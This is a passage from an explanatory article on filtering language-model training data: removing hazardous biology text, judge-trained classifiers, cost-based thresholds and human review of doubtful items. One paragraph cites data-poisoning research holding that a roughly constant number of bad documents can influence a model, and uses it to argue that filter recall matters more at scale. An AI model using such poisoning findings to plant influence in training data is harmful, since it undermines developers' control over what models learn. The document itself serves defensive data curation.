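A second experiment trained a larger model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the filtering errors were real. A narrow filter dropped only biology articles, and a broad one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less training a model would need on unfiltered data to match the filtered model's performance, so a higher figure means a greater loss of knowledge.

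| | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The broad filter removed barely more biology than the narrow one but did far more damage to performance in neighbouring subjects. Both filters improved performance in general subjects, because the training time they freed went to those subjects.

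The Spanish result seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where a filter with about 98% recall left the model with little hazardous knowledge. The results may differ because almost any Spanish story teaches some Spanish, whereas a specific fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents. The measures also differed, since Shilov and colleagues measured how well very small models predict text, not whether they can answer questions.

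Research on data poisoning suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If this also holds for hazardous documents that a filter misses, the same recall is less safe in a larger collection, because more of these documents remain even when their share is the same. For example, if 1% of documents are hazardous, a filter with 95% recall would leave 500 of them in a collection of 1 million documents and 50,000 in a collection of 100 million.

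### Classifiers trained on a judge's labels

Running a large judge on billions of pages is too expensive, so developers use it to label a sample, then train a small classifier to reproduce the labels and run the classifier on everything. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, a judge with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million pages. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from a sample of these and then labelled 23.6 billion pages, about 50 times as fast as the judge.

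A judge's random errors partly cancel when a classifier is trained on its labels. If the judge accepts some pages of one kind and rejects others, the classifier learns the average. Consistent errors don't cancel, so if the judge always wrongly rejects one kind of page, the classifier learns to reject it too.

Ali and colleagues found signs of both effects in JQL, their filter for educational web pages. They trained a separate classifier on the scores of each of three judges. On average, the classifiers agreed with human scores slightly better than the judges did, partly because they could give fractional scores. But each classifier also learned its judge's tendency to score high or low. The one trained on Gemma's scores tended to score highest and the one trained on Llama's lowest, so a fixed cut-off of 3 out of 5 would have kept different amounts of text depending on the classifier.

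The researchers therefore set the cut-off by rank and kept a page only if all three classifiers placed it above the chosen percentile. They then trained models with 2 billion parameters in 13 languages and compared them with models trained on text from an existing heuristic filter.

| Cut-off | Text kept, against heuristic filter | Final benchmark result, against heuristic filter |
|---|---|---|
| 60th percentile | +4.8% | +4.6% |
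| 70th percentile | −15.8% | +7.2% |

Ranking pages corrects for a judge that scores everything too high, but not for one that misranks a certain kind of page. For example, if all three judges undervalued practical advice on cooking forums, requiring them to agree would not keep that advice in the training data.

A classifier can also add its own errors, which average agreement may not reveal. *Essential-Web v1.0* compared the judge and the small classifier with two stronger models. On random pages, average kappa fell only from 0.74 for the judge to 0.71 for the classifier, but individual labels changed much more.

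| Label | Judge | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, such as mathematics | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Damage from converting the page to text | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Depth of reasoning | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Using the small classifier would barely weaken a filter that selects mathematics pages, but it would make one that removes damaged pages unreliable. The developer therefore needs to check the classifier on the exact label the filter uses. The higher values for reasoning and correctness show closer agreement with the two reference models, but this does not prove greater accuracy.

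### Setting the threshold from the two costs

If the judge or classifier returns a probability p that the true answer is yes, the developer can choose how high p must be before the filter acts on it. Acting on a yes is worthwhile when:

p > cost of a false yes / (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no)

If keeping a bad pair does five times as much harm as losing a good one, the fine-tuning filter should keep a pair only when its probability of being good is above 5/6, or 83%. If missing a hazardous document is 99 times as bad as deleting a harmless one, a removal filter should delete any document with more than a 1% probability of being hazardous.

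The main two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* used a threshold of 0.0105. If the classifier's scores were true probabilities, this threshold would imply that missing a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as wrongly deleting a harmless one. The researchers settled on a value that removed about 5% of the documents in the final training phase, and did not derive it by comparing the harm from each kind of error.

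Scores are often poor probabilities. The small relevance judges, for example, were over 95% confident even when wrong. A safer method is to count the errors at several thresholds on a hand-labelled sample and scale the counts up to the whole collection. These invented figures are for the same million documents, with a loss of 1 for each harmless document deleted.

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Hazardous left | Harmless deleted | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
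|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.8% | 2,000 | 1,980 | 21,980 | 201,980 | 2,001,980 |
| Middle | 95% | 98% | 500 | 19,800 | 24,800 | 69,800 | 519,800 |
| Low | 99% | 90% | 100 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 109,000 | 199,000 |

Nobody can say exactly how much harm a missed hazardous document does, but a rough estimate may be enough to choose a threshold. The middle threshold does the least total harm of the three whenever a miss is between about 12 and 198 times as harmful as a wrong deletion. This assumes that each additional error of the same kind does equal harm, which is false if the model learns most of the hazardous material from the first few documents.

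For general quality filters, the exact threshold may matter little. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) includes a simulation in which 30% of the data was clean. The final error hardly changed when the filter kept anywhere from 20% to 50% of the data. It nearly doubled when the filter kept everything and more than tripled when the filter kept only 1%, so an extremely strict filter was worse than none. The data was synthetic, however, and the Spanish experiment suggests that the threshold matters more for removal filters.

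### What to do with doubtful items

An item near the threshold is worth sending to a person when the best automatic decision has a higher expected loss than a review. In the fine-tuning example, suppose the loss is 1 for dropping a good pair, 5 for keeping a bad one and 0.5 for a review. If p is the probability that a pair is good, dropping it has an expected loss of p, and keeping it has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − p). Both exceed 0.5 when p is between 50% and 90%, so a person should review those pairs, while the filter drops pairs below that range and keeps pairs above it. This assumes that the probabilities are accurate and the reviewer is always right.

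Human review is practical for a few hundred fine-tuning tasks but not for millions of web pages. At that scale, a second automatic check can replace the human reviewer. *Deep Ignorance* used a classifier to check the documents that matched its keywords. Building and running this two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The developer can also keep a doubtful item but reduce its weight, so that it changes the model less during training. This suits ordinary web text, because a page of uncertain quality may still be useful. It is a poor choice for fine-tuning examples that may contain the wrong response, and for hazardous documents, because a model might still learn a dangerous fact from a low-weight copy. None of the experiments above tested reduced weights, so a developer would need to compare them with dropping the items.

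For hazardous text, a developer can also use the removable-parameter method, leaving doubtful documents unlabelled for the network to sort during training. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues left 90% of the non-biology text unlabelled. But the method changes how the model trains, and on general subjects it lost the equivalent of about 5% of the training computation.

Dropping doubtful items takes the least work and is often sensible when the pool is large. But for the folding rule, the doubtful items are likely to include the 76% dough and the very sticky dough, so dropping them all would leave the same easy matches that an over-literal judge would keep. The developer can avoid this by grouping the doubtful items by type and having a person review enough of each type to keep some good examples in the training set.
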